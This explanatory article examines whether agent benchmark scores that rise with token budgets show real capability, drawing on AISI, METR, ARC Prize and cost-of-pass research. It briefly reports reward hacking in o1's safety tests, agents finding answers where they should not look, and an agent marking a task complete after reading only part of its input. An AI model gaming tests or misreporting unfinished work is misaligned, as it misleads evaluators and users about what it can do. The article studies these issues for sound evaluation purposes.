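# Do benchmark scores that rise steeply with token budgets show real capability or metric gaming?

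## Agents, tokens and benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding which attempts succeed, and a benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that a system gets right. In early tests of large language models, the tasks were mostly questions that the model answered in a single response. Many of the systems now tested are agents, which are language models that work in a loop. An agent takes an action, such as running a command on a computer, observes the result and chooses the next action, without a person directing it between steps. How well it does depends partly on how long the tester lets it run. Testers often measure that allowance in tokens, the units of text (a short word, or a piece of a longer one) that a model reads and writes. Many agents score much higher when the allowance is large, and people disagree about what the rise shows.

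The model itself only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, builds the prompts, runs the tools, manages the memory and decides when to stop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, as the AI developer Anthropic also says in its guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The same model may get a different score in a different harness.

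### One attempt at one task

Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line work, has 89 tasks, including building the core of the Linux operating system from source code. Each task has a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows one valid way to complete the task, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 86 of these tasks. Most of the team work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

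If the task is the Linux build, the harness sends the model the instruction and a description of two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python code. At each call, the model reasons in text for up to 16,000 tokens and then writes a command, perhaps to list the files. The harness runs the command, stopping it with an error if it takes more than 180 seconds, adds the output to the record of the attempt, and calls the model again with the longer record. The model finds an error message there, changes a setting and tries again. This can go on for a long time. The tasks in *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026), which were collected from everyday uses of AI, take an average of 90 tool calls, 1 million tokens and hours of running.

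The model reads most of those tokens as input, often many times. It keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to resend the whole record each time, and every token in it counts again. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens. The first call reads 2,000, the second 4,000 and the sixtieth 120,000. By then the record is about as long as a novel, but the model has read about 3.7 million tokens in all, because the total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. A model can also take in only so much text in one call, so the record cannot grow indefinitely. When it passed 130,000 tokens, the harness that McFadyen and colleagues used had the model replace the older turns with a summary, a step testers call compaction. Compaction lets the attempt continue well past the model's reading limit but loses some detail.

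When the model judges that the job is done, it submits its work, and a grader decides whether the attempt succeeded. The grader can be a program, a person or a model. On Terminal-Bench, it is a program that runs the task's tests and returns pass or fail. A good grader checks the state of the environment and ignores the agent's own account of it. Anthropic gives the example of an AI travel agent that reports that it has booked a flight, where the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

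Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard accepts one submission per attempt, but McFadyen and colleagues let the model submit repeatedly and counted the attempt as correct if any submission passed. In one condition, the harness confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In the other, it reported whether the answer was correct, which testers call oracle feedback, and ended the attempt at the first correct one. With oracle feedback, 66% of the Terminal-Bench attempts ended in a correct answer, 21% ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer, and 13% reached the budget of 10 million tokens.

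A run that hits its limit still receives a score, which is nearly always "incorrect", according to AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for the testing software behind these experiments. An agent that was one step from finishing therefore counts the same in the final percentage as one that had no idea what to do. Hu (2026) observes in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that most agent benchmarks record only whether each run passed or failed. In a re-run of Terminal-Bench, Hu found that some models with tied scores differed more than tenfold on the quantity that the tests discarded.

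### What a limit counts

A token budget is the most tokens an agent may use on one attempt at a task, but evaluations differ in which tokens they count. McFadyen and colleagues count the input, output and reasoning tokens of the model under test and exclude those of any second model used for grading. The AISI software counts all tokens by default, but a tester can have it count only output tokens (which include reasoning), or a mixture such as a tenth of the input plus all the output.

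Whether a token budget counts only output or all tokens matters a great deal because agents reread so much text. In the experiments in *Workerville* (2026), a study of the safety of agents in organisations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 250 million tokens and wrote 7 million. A budget of 10 million output tokens would have covered all of those runs, while 10 million tokens of input and output combined would have covered about 4% of them.

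A limit in dollars differs from a limit in tokens because prices vary between models and between kinds of token. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes AISI's estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Crosley also corrects a figure of $12,500 for a run of the same size on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That figure applies the output price of $125 per million to every token, but the input price is $25 per million.

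Some testers cap the number of turns, or calls to the model. Later turns use more tokens because the record of the run is longer. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgements about scientific ideas, instead capped messages, which also include the results of tool calls. Raising the cap from 15 to 30 or 50 messages often increased token use more than proportionally. Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, use caps of 50 to 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that this range corresponds to 473,000 to 16 million tokens, so five times as many turns use about 34 times as many tokens.

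The time a run takes depends on things unrelated to the model's ability, such as how busy the provider's servers are. The AISI software therefore offers two clocks, one of which excludes waiting time. Terminal-Bench sets its limits in ordinary clock time, from ten minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task.

Readers of a published score often cannot find out which of these limits applied. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed for the benchmarks they studied, 69% stated no token budget, 77% no time limit and 93% no cap on turns.

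### One long run or several short ones

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A tester with 10 million tokens for a task can use them all in one attempt, which is serial spending, or divide them among ten separate attempts of 1 million each, which is parallel spending.

A long run lets the agent explore, notice mistakes and fix them. Ten short runs give it fresh starts, so a bad plan in one doesn't affect the others. But ten attempts produce ten answers, and something has to choose among them. One common method avoids this choice by counting the task as solved if any attempt passes. This gives pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits tasks where a correct answer is easy to recognise, but it overstates the agent's ability on other tasks.

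Whether several short attempts or one long attempt scores higher depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at the same total token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the models answered without tools, ten short attempts scored 61% by the any-attempt rule and one long attempt scored 42%. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems that the models worked on with code, ten short attempts scored 65% and one long attempt scored 63%. The short attempts pulled ahead on FrontierMath only once the total approached 10 million tokens, because below that each one had too few tokens to work with.

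### From o1 to runs of 100 million tokens

The curve of accuracy against test-time compute became widely known in September 2024, when OpenAI presented o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) charted o1's accuracy on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, against compute. Accuracy climbed steadily along a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor.

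The same announcement reported higher scores when the model produced many answers to each problem in parallel. o1 averaged 74% on the exam with one answer per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. A version of o1 with further training in programming scored 213 points under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

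Costs rose along with the scores. OpenAI's next model, o3, cost about $3,000 per task at its highest compute setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, according to the early commentary *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*.

Agents took longer to benefit from large budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, reports that extra budget rarely changed the results of older models because the agents lost track of their work or could not recover from a failure. From November 2025, newer models began to make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size on cybersecurity tasks. By April 2026, AISI was giving agents 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed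 the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that its performance was still improving at the token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* mentions that one model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, points out that some models now keep improving well past the most compute they ever used on a task in training. He argues that this makes tests for dangerous abilities much harder to run. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Brown proposed that evaluators replace single scores with curves of performance against compute.

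Scores do not always rise steeply with budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared security agents on two benchmarks. On Cybench, which tests offensive skills, success rose with spending. On BOTS v1, where agents investigate attacks by searching through logs, the top-scoring model spent less than some of its rivals. Agents on BOTS v1 often used the extra budget to run more searches after they had already missed the important clue.

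### Four readings of one rise

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a model on 100 tasks. The model scores 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens per task, counting input, output and reasoning, and 60% with a budget of 50 million, with no retraining in between. People disagree about what the 40 additional solved tasks show, and in particular how much of the gain is metric gaming, which means changing a score without changing the ability it is supposed to measure.

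Scores that rise steeply with token budgets may show real ability that takes many tokens to use. On this reading, the model could do the work all along but couldn't finish it within 1 million tokens. The Last Ones is consistent with this, since no model that AISI tested completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. The 60% score at 50 million tokens would then be the better guide to what the model can do.

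Steep score gains may reflect luck and selection. Suppose a model solves 19 of 100 tasks every time and has a 1.4% chance of solving each of the other 81 on any fresh try, which uses a million tokens. One try per task gives an expected score of 20%. Fifty tries per task, with credit for any success, give 60%. The curve is as steep as before, but the model is almost always wrong on most of the tasks, and someone without the answer key might be unable to tell which of its fifty answers to use.

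Steep rises in score may also reflect metric gaming by the model itself. A longer run gives the model more time to find the answers somewhere or a fault in the test that it can exploit. OpenAI noted instances of this behaviour, which it calls reward hacking, in the safety tests of o1. However, a grader's rules do not always distinguish correctly between cheating and a legitimate solution. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy, but Anthropic judged its solution better for the customer than the expected one.

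Or the rise may matter less than the token budget at which a developer chooses to report its score. Both scores in the example are true, so a developer can publish the 60% to look ahead of its competitors or the 20% to show that its model is too weak to be dangerous. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That difference could put it over a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's or government's rules require safeguards or delay.

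Several of these can be true of one curve. Of the 40 extra tasks, the agent might have solved 25 through long, legitimate work, 10 by luck and 5 by finding answers where it should not have looked. The developer might also have chosen 50 million tokens because the result looked best there.

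## What counts as real capability when success depends on spending

Take again the model that solves 20 of 100 tasks with a budget of 1 million tokens each and 60 with a budget of 50 million. To say that this model can do 60 of the tasks is to infer, from what happened in one test, what it could do for someone who used it. The inference rests on four premises:

1. The agent did the intended task.
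2. It had only the help that a real user would have.
3. Someone relevant can afford the budget.
4. The success would recur on fresh tasks.

If all the premises hold, the higher score reflects a real ability, though using it may take 50 million tokens each time. The premises matter more at larger budgets, because an agent that works for longer has more chances to succeed by accident and costs more to run.

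### The premises and the objections to them

An attempt can pass without doing the task, because graders make mistakes and some scores are noisy. In *Expenditure Horizon* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes six long runs in which agents worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the least time. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest result appears to make progress even if none of its changes helps. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress this way, but METR retested their final programs and found them no faster than the starting point. Retesting is the best way to tell real gains from noise. The gains of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 held up when retested, although METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only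 about 70% of the best models' changes.

An agent may also get help in a test that a user couldn't give it. Oracle feedback depends on an answer key, which nobody with an unsolved maths problem has. But Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Agents That Matter* that coding competitions often supply test cases, so an agent can keep trying until its program passes. Programmers at work often have tests too, and for them the retries are fair. The tester therefore has to compare the feedback in the test with the feedback in the job. Knowledge can also be a form of help. METR's agents started from a speedrun record of March 2026, and an agent that knew of later records, from its training or the internet, would have looked better than it was.

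In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) worries that record results are becoming "the Formula 1 of AI performance", which shows what is possible but not what is practical. He used a METR chart of cost against time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate (here 50%). On tasks of about an hour and a half, the limit of its ability, OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 per hour of human work, compared with about $120 for a software engineer. Ord cautions that the chart's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high.

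One reply is that prices fall quickly. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) found that between May 2024 and February 2025, the lowest cost of a correct answer halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and about every 7.1 months on the AIME. What is affordable also depends on who is paying. Slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, contrast typical safety tests, which cost under $100, with the $10 million a state could spend.

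Falling prices only partly answer the objection. METR quotes a conclusion from *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, that a fixed level of ability gets much cheaper over time while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. A forecast based on record scores could therefore predict abilities before most people can afford to use them. But a model that can do a job for $1 million still has that ability, even if few people can pay for it.

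A score may also depend on which tasks are in the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues found that many agent benchmarks have too few held-out tasks, or none, so developers can end up, sometimes unintentionally, with agents that rely on shortcuts specific to the benchmark. Testing on unpublished tasks can help check for this. In an early example from December 2024, a preview version of o3 attempted 400 public ARC-AGI puzzles and 100 that the organisers had kept largely private, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). When it generated 1,024 samples per puzzle instead of 6, its score rose from 82.8% to 91.5% on the public puzzles and from 75.7% to 87.5% on the private ones. Familiarity may have raised the public scores, but it doesn't explain why extra compute helped at least as much on the private set. All 500 puzzles were of one kind, though, so the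 results are weaker evidence of capability on other work.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a program finds a password by trying every combination. A four-digit password has only 10,000 combinations, so if nothing limits the number of tries, the program always succeeds with very little computation. It satisfies all four premises, and it would be odd to deny that it can find the password. But it has no skill at working passwords out, which becomes clear when they get longer. Each extra digit multiplies the number of combinations by ten, and at a billion tries a second, a 20-digit password could take more than 3,000 years.

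ARC-AGI had a version of this problem. According to ARC Prize, simple programs that enumerated possible solutions had scored up to 50% on the puzzles years before GPT-4o scored only 5%. A system could therefore score fairly high with hardly any understanding of the puzzles. The four premises can establish that a system gets a job done, but not how.

A student given a week instead of an hour will usually hand in better work. The extra time isn't cheating, but whether the better work shows more ability depends on the assignment. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) separates two reasons why an agent's spending may grow. The agent may be doing larger tasks, which would also take a person longer, or it may be spending more relative to what a person would cost on the same task. A student who spends a week on a week-long project is working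 at a normal pace, while one who needs 40 hours for a one-hour exam can do the problems but takes 40 times as long as usual.

Greenblatt suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came from agents doing larger tasks at a similar fraction of the human cost. Ord replied that on METR's curves, the cost at which a model's returns run out can still rise from one model to the next, even per hour of human work. Greenblatt answered that these curves come from cutting off long runs early. An agent planning for a large budget may leave essential steps until late, so the curves probably understate what it could do if it planned for a small one. This also weakens Ord's estimates of hourly cost, which he took from the same type of chart.

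When a benchmark counts any success among many attempts, a high score can reflect ability or just the number of attempts. A lottery player, for example, can guarantee a win by buying every ticket. A draw of six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 combinations, so at $2 a ticket this costs about $28 million. The player has succeeded if the task was to hold a winning ticket, but has shown no ability to predict the numbers and would have to spend another $28 million to guarantee the next win. The lottery draw also reveals which ticket won, while a patient given fifty different diagnoses by an AI system would still have to choose among them.

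A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries may be the hardest case. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models learn to reason, defines two thresholds for the chance that a model solves a given task. Success is practically impossible below the lower threshold, which is tiny. The paper treats the ability as stable, and no longer a matter of "lucky guesses", once the chance exceeds the upper threshold. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would normally fall between the two, but the upper threshold can be any number above zero, so the definition alone doesn't determine whether the model has the ability.

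Whether a low success rate is useful in practice depends greatly on the cost of checking answers. Suppose each try costs $1 and about one in 1,000 succeeds. If a computer can check the answers for almost nothing, a success costs about $1,000 on average, which would be a bargain for an important mathematical proof. If an expert has to spend $50 worth of time on each answer, a success costs about $51,000. The success rate may also be very uncertain. If it is estimated from one success in 1,000 tries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, so even with free checking the average cost of a success could be anywhere from about $180 to $40,000.

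### Curves, retries and efficiency

Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, proposes curves because he sees capability as a function of spending. He argues that a single number hides trends in both capability and safety, because longer reasoning, more elaborate harnesses and teams of agents keep raising performance as spending grows. On this view, there is no need to look for one budget that shows what a model can really do. The student performs at one level after an hour and another after a week, and both are real. A curve also shows whether a model was still improving when the test ended. If it was, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, as AISI points out.

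But a curve doesn't show whether the gains came from retries or from longer work. Kapoor and colleagues raised this concern in July 2024, when agents were much weaker. They cited AlphaCode, an early programming system, whose success rate rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. They concluded that there was seemingly no limit to the amount of compute that could raise accuracy. If so, anyone could top a leaderboard by spending more.

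Kapoor and colleagues compared three elaborate agents with simple methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One method called the same model up to five times until its program passed the example tests. Another did the same but made the model's output slightly more random each time. A third started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones after each failure. The method that added randomness was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more than it did, and the other cost over 50 times more. Developers had credited planning, reflection and debugging for their agents' high scores, but had not checked whether plain retrying would do as well. Kapoor and colleagues therefore called retrying a "scientifically meaningless" way to raise accuracy and argued that evaluations must control for cost.

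Their experiment shows that researchers can credit a gain to the wrong cause. The gain can still be useful, since a programmer who has tests to run can benefit from retries. Without an automatic check, though, common ways of choosing among answers stop improving after several hundred samples, according to a finding from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) that METR quotes. HumanEval's problems are also short, and Kapoor and colleagues allowed that planning and reflection might matter on harder ones. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) repeats the argument for reporting cost, and the public results it uses from tau-bench, a test of agents that deal with users, include costs.

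Brown and Kapoor's group agree that a score is incomplete without its cost. ARC Prize goes further and treats efficiency as part of intelligence. François Chollet, its co-founder, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By that definition, solving a puzzle for thousands of dollars counts for less than solving it for $5, which is roughly what ARC Prize paid people per puzzle. After the o3 test, ARC Prize required reported results to include efficiency. The 75.7% score qualified for its public leaderboard, but the 87.5% score did not, because that run exceeded the $10,000 limit.

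ARC Prize argued that o3's higher score was more than brute force, because o3 could adapt to new puzzles in a way that earlier models could not, and no amount of extra compute would have given GPT-4 such results. This position is reasonable, since a system can have a new ability and still use it inefficiently. Whether a success shows real capability is therefore a separate question from how efficiently the system achieved it.

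Dollars are an awkward measure of efficiency because prices change. The high-compute run of o3 used about 57 million tokens per puzzle. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that in 2025 ARC Prize revised its first estimate of $3,000 per puzzle to possibly $30,000. ARC Prize's page now gives $4,560. For the cheaper run on the 400 public puzzles, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives a cost of $6,677, and the current figure is $66,772. The runs had not changed, so these revisions can't reflect any difference in o3's intelligence. Customers also couldn't buy this performance at any of these prices, since the o3 released to the public in 2025 was, according to ARC Prize, a different model from the preview.

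Kapoor and colleagues suggest that researchers who compare models scientifically should use compute or another measure that is more stable than dollar cost. They suggest that buyers should use dollars, because buyers need to know about changes in price.

### Measures that include the cost

METR has published a review of ways to summarise how an agent's performance depends on spending. We write s(x) for the agent's score with a budget of x, and h(x) for a person's score with the same budget. The budget can be in dollars, tokens or hours, as long as the unit is the same for both.

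Testers usually choose a budget and report a model's score at that budget. METR considers this adequate if the score hardly changes with the budget. If the score keeps rising, the choice of budget can determine which model looks better.

A tester can instead fix a target score t and find the smallest expenditure x for which s(x) ≥ t. This measure, expenditure at fixed score, suits someone who needs a certain standard of work and wants to spend as little as possible to get it. It has no finite value for a model that never reaches the target.

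The expenditure horizon is the largest budget x at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same money, so that s(x) ≥ h(x). METR expects many tasks to have such a point because agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. If an agent does better at every budget, there is no finite horizon.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun. It estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that a person needs about 16 hours to make the training 1% faster, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this to $2,500. The agents' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. At the upper end, $3,000 spent on the agent bought an improvement of about 1.2%, the same as a person would have delivered for that money, and a person would have delivered more for any larger sum. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only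 tokens would have missed most of the spending. The Decoder compares these horizons with an estimated $250,000 of total human effort on the problem, and notes that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5.

Cost-of-pass, which Erol and colleagues introduced, is the average cost of getting one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = C / R

Here C is the average cost of one attempt and R is the chance that it succeeds. If the attempts are independent, an agent needs an average of 1/R attempts to succeed once. An agent that spends $2 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time therefore has a cost-of-pass of $8. If it never succeeds, the cost is infinite. The formula leaves out the cost of recognising a correct answer, which can be most of the total, as it was when the expert had to check 1,000 answers.

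Cost-of-pass helps distinguish luck from longer work because independent retries don't change it. In the earlier tasks, each million-token try had a 1.4% chance of success. Allowing up to fifty tries, stopping at the first success, raises the chance to about 51%, while the cost-of-pass stays at about 71 million tokens. Likewise, in the lottery, a single $2 ticket and a full set both cost about $28 million per expected win. But if a long run solves a task that short runs never solve, the task's cost-of-pass falls from infinity to a finite number.

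Other methods can raise the cost of a correct answer. Erol and colleagues tested majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer counts. Across six sets of questions, voting among three or four answers never lowered that cost below what the same group of models already achieved.

These measures can rank the same two models differently. Suppose a benchmark gives the following scores, with budgets per task:

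| | $1 | $10 | $50 | $500 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Model B | 10% | 45% | 70% | 85% | 86% |
| Human expert | 0% | 15% | 52% | 85% | 95% |

At a budget of $10, Model A scores 50% and Model B scores 45%. At $50, B leads by 70% to 52%. A reaches 50% for $10, which is less than B needs, but only B ever reaches 70%, and it does so for $50. The expenditure horizon, the budget at which the human expert catches up, is $50 for A and $500 for B.

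If each attempt uses its whole $1 budget and all tasks are treated alike, A's cost-of-pass is $1 / 0.40 = $2.50 and B's is $1 / 0.10 = $10, so A costs a quarter as much per success. But this average hides a difference between tasks. A stops improving at 52%, which suggests that its cost-of-pass is infinite for almost half of the tasks and that spending more on A for those tasks would be wasted.

A company with thousands of routine tasks would benefit from trying A first and passing its failures to B or a person, if it can recognise those failures cheaply. An evaluator who wants to know whether some dangerous task is achievable should look at what B does with $500, since they would learn little from A's low cost per success.

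## How a score is measured against a token budget

A scaling curve plots a benchmark score against the tokens, money or time an agent is allowed to use. The company choosing between Model A and Model B had scores at five budgets. To plot the curve, a tester has to decide when a run earns credit and what to put on the horizontal axis. Both decisions can change how steep the rise looks.

### From single runs to a curve

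The cheapest method is to give every run a large budget and note when it succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues did this. For each run i, they recorded its best score, sᵢ, and the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score, tᵢ. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, sᵢ is 1 if any of the run's answers was correct and 0 otherwise. The curve for one run is then a single step:

Sᵢ(t) = 0 if t < tᵢ

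Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if t ≥ tᵢ

The curve for the benchmark is the mean of these steps over all N runs:

S(t) = (S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N

Suppose a tester makes four runs, each with a budget of 10 million tokens of input, output and reasoning. Run 1 finds the correct answer after 400,000 tokens, run 2 after 2 million and run 3 after 8 million. Run 4 never finds it.

| Tokens used | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Curve |
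|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 million | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 5 million | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 million | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |

With thousands of runs, the steps are so small that the curve looks smooth. It can still be imprecise, because every point comes from the same runs. If run 1 succeeded early by luck, that luck raises the curve by 25 points from 400,000 tokens onwards.

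This kind of curve can never fall, because a run keeps any credit it earns. If run 2 replaced its correct answer with a wrong one at 3 million tokens, the curve would look the same, but a user who took the last answer would get the wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues checked how much this matters by scoring only the first or the last answer of each run in which the model got no feedback. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a second model grades against doctors' criteria, because models reached a good answer and then made it worse. Solve rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct repair kept it.

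HealthBench also gives partial credit, and the formula makes its curve too low at small budgets. A run that scores 0.4 early and 0.5 later gets no credit until it reaches 0.5.

### One long run or a separate run for each budget

Taking the scores at smaller budgets from a single 10-million-token run is cheaper than running the agent separately at each budget. Separate runs at 1, 2, 5 and 10 million tokens would use up to 18 million, and the single run also covers every budget in between. But METR (2026) points out that the two methods are comparable only if an agent's actions depend on what has already happened, not on how many tokens it expects to use. People, for example, plan a job differently when they have a week than when they have a day.

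In the example, run 2 might have spent its first 1.2 million tokens reading documentation because it had no reason to hurry. The curve counts it as a failure at 1 million. If the agent had known its budget was 1 million, it might have skipped most of the reading and finished in time. The score at 1 million would then have been 50%, and the rise to 10 million would have been 25 points instead of 50. Cutting long runs short can therefore make a curve too steep, which is also why Greenblatt distrusts METR's cost curves. METR would ideally tell both agents and people their budget and the scoring rule, but it says the size of the effect is unclear.

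Some experiments tell agents how much of their budget is left. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), agents that could see their remaining budget chose different strategies when it was large and when it was small, and got better results with fewer resources. Without this information, one agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its budget searching the web by brute force and failed to answer the question.

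The prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives the agent a token budget that covers only its own reasoning and code, and instructs it to set a token count for each step in advance. After each step, the agent learns how many tokens remain. This budget is easier to plan for than one that includes input, because an agent can't know how long a tool's reply will be.

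An agent may manage its budget badly even when told what it is. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had five leading agents estimate at each step the least and the most budget they would still need, and raise an alert if they were unlikely to finish. The correlation between an agent's strength and its budget awareness was only about 0.35.

In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to turn their own ability at a task into something cheap that could do the task at scale. Many ran out of tokens, and some improved substantially when the experimenters removed the limit, although most still fell short of the underlying model's own performance. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often stopped too soon instead. In one run it opened the input file, received a warning that the tool had shown only the first 50 KB, delivered 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens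 left. The score for that run therefore reflects the use of only about 50,000 tokens.

### How much the usual budgets miss

McFadyen and colleagues used their curves to estimate how much testers miss by stopping at commonly used budgets. They drew on 12 models and seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models attempted five benchmarks, with five runs per task without feedback and five with oracle feedback, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs. The other two benchmarks came from AISI's earlier cybersecurity tests, which also used five runs per task and told the model when it had succeeded. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must get past the security of a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, and five attempted The Last Ones.

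The largest budgets, counting input, output and reasoning tokens, were 5 million for Humanity's Last Exam, 10 million for Terminal-Bench, FrontierMath and HealthBench, 30 million for SWE-Bench Pro, 50 million for the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million for The Last Ones. The harness used compaction to keep long runs going. In the main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended if a second model judged that three or more in a row were equivalent.

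To define a usual budget, McFadyen and colleagues used published token limits for three of the five main benchmarks. For the other two, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, they worked out how many tokens their own runs had used when the usual time or turn limit would have ended the run. They then measured the gain from the top of the usual range to their own largest budget, averaged over the six models. The last column below shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

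| Benchmark | Tasks | Top of usual range | Largest budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

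The FrontierMath result is uncertain. The gain of 11.7 points is about 1.4 problems out of only 12, and McFadyen and colleagues report a margin of ±11.0 points, almost as large as the gain. The problems are also public, so some may have been in the newer models' training data. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with oracle feedback and 8.3 without it.

Terminal-Bench's budget grew by only 37%, so its small gain is about the same per tenfold increase as FrontierMath's. HealthBench is the clearest case where more tokens don't help, since a budget more than 600 times larger added almost nothing to the score.

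AISI's blog post about the same research gives a very different impression, reporting that larger budgets raised performance on software tasks (Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro) by about 25%. The difference comes mainly from the starting point. The blog post's range runs from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while the paper's starts at 7.3 million on Terminal-Bench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, so the two ranges don't overlap on SWE-Bench Pro. Both results can be true if most of the improvement comes between 1 million and 10 million tokens. A tester would then miss much of the improvement at the shorter of the common limits but little at the longest.

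The blog post's percentages are also probably relative increases, not percentage points. It gives an increase of about 22% for Humanity's Last Exam between 1 million and 5 million tokens. The paper's curve can't fall and rises by only 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, so the gain over the blog post's narrower range can't be more than that. A rise from 34% to 42% would fit both sources because it is a gain of 8 points, or nearly a quarter of the starting score. On Terminal-Bench, a 25% relative increase that ended at 66% would be a gain of about 13 points.

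### When a curve has levelled off

A plateau is the part of a curve where more budget adds almost nothing. To decide whether a curve had reached one, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the largest budget, which they call the cap, with the score at half that budget:

slope at the cap = (S(cap) − S(cap / 2)) / log₁₀ 2

The slope, in points per tenfold increase in tokens, is the score gain from doubling the budget divided by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30). The paper counts a slope below 1 as a plateau. A model that scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 62% at 10 million has a slope of 6.6, so it is still improving. If it scores 60.2% at 10 million, the slope is about 0.7 and it has reached a plateau.

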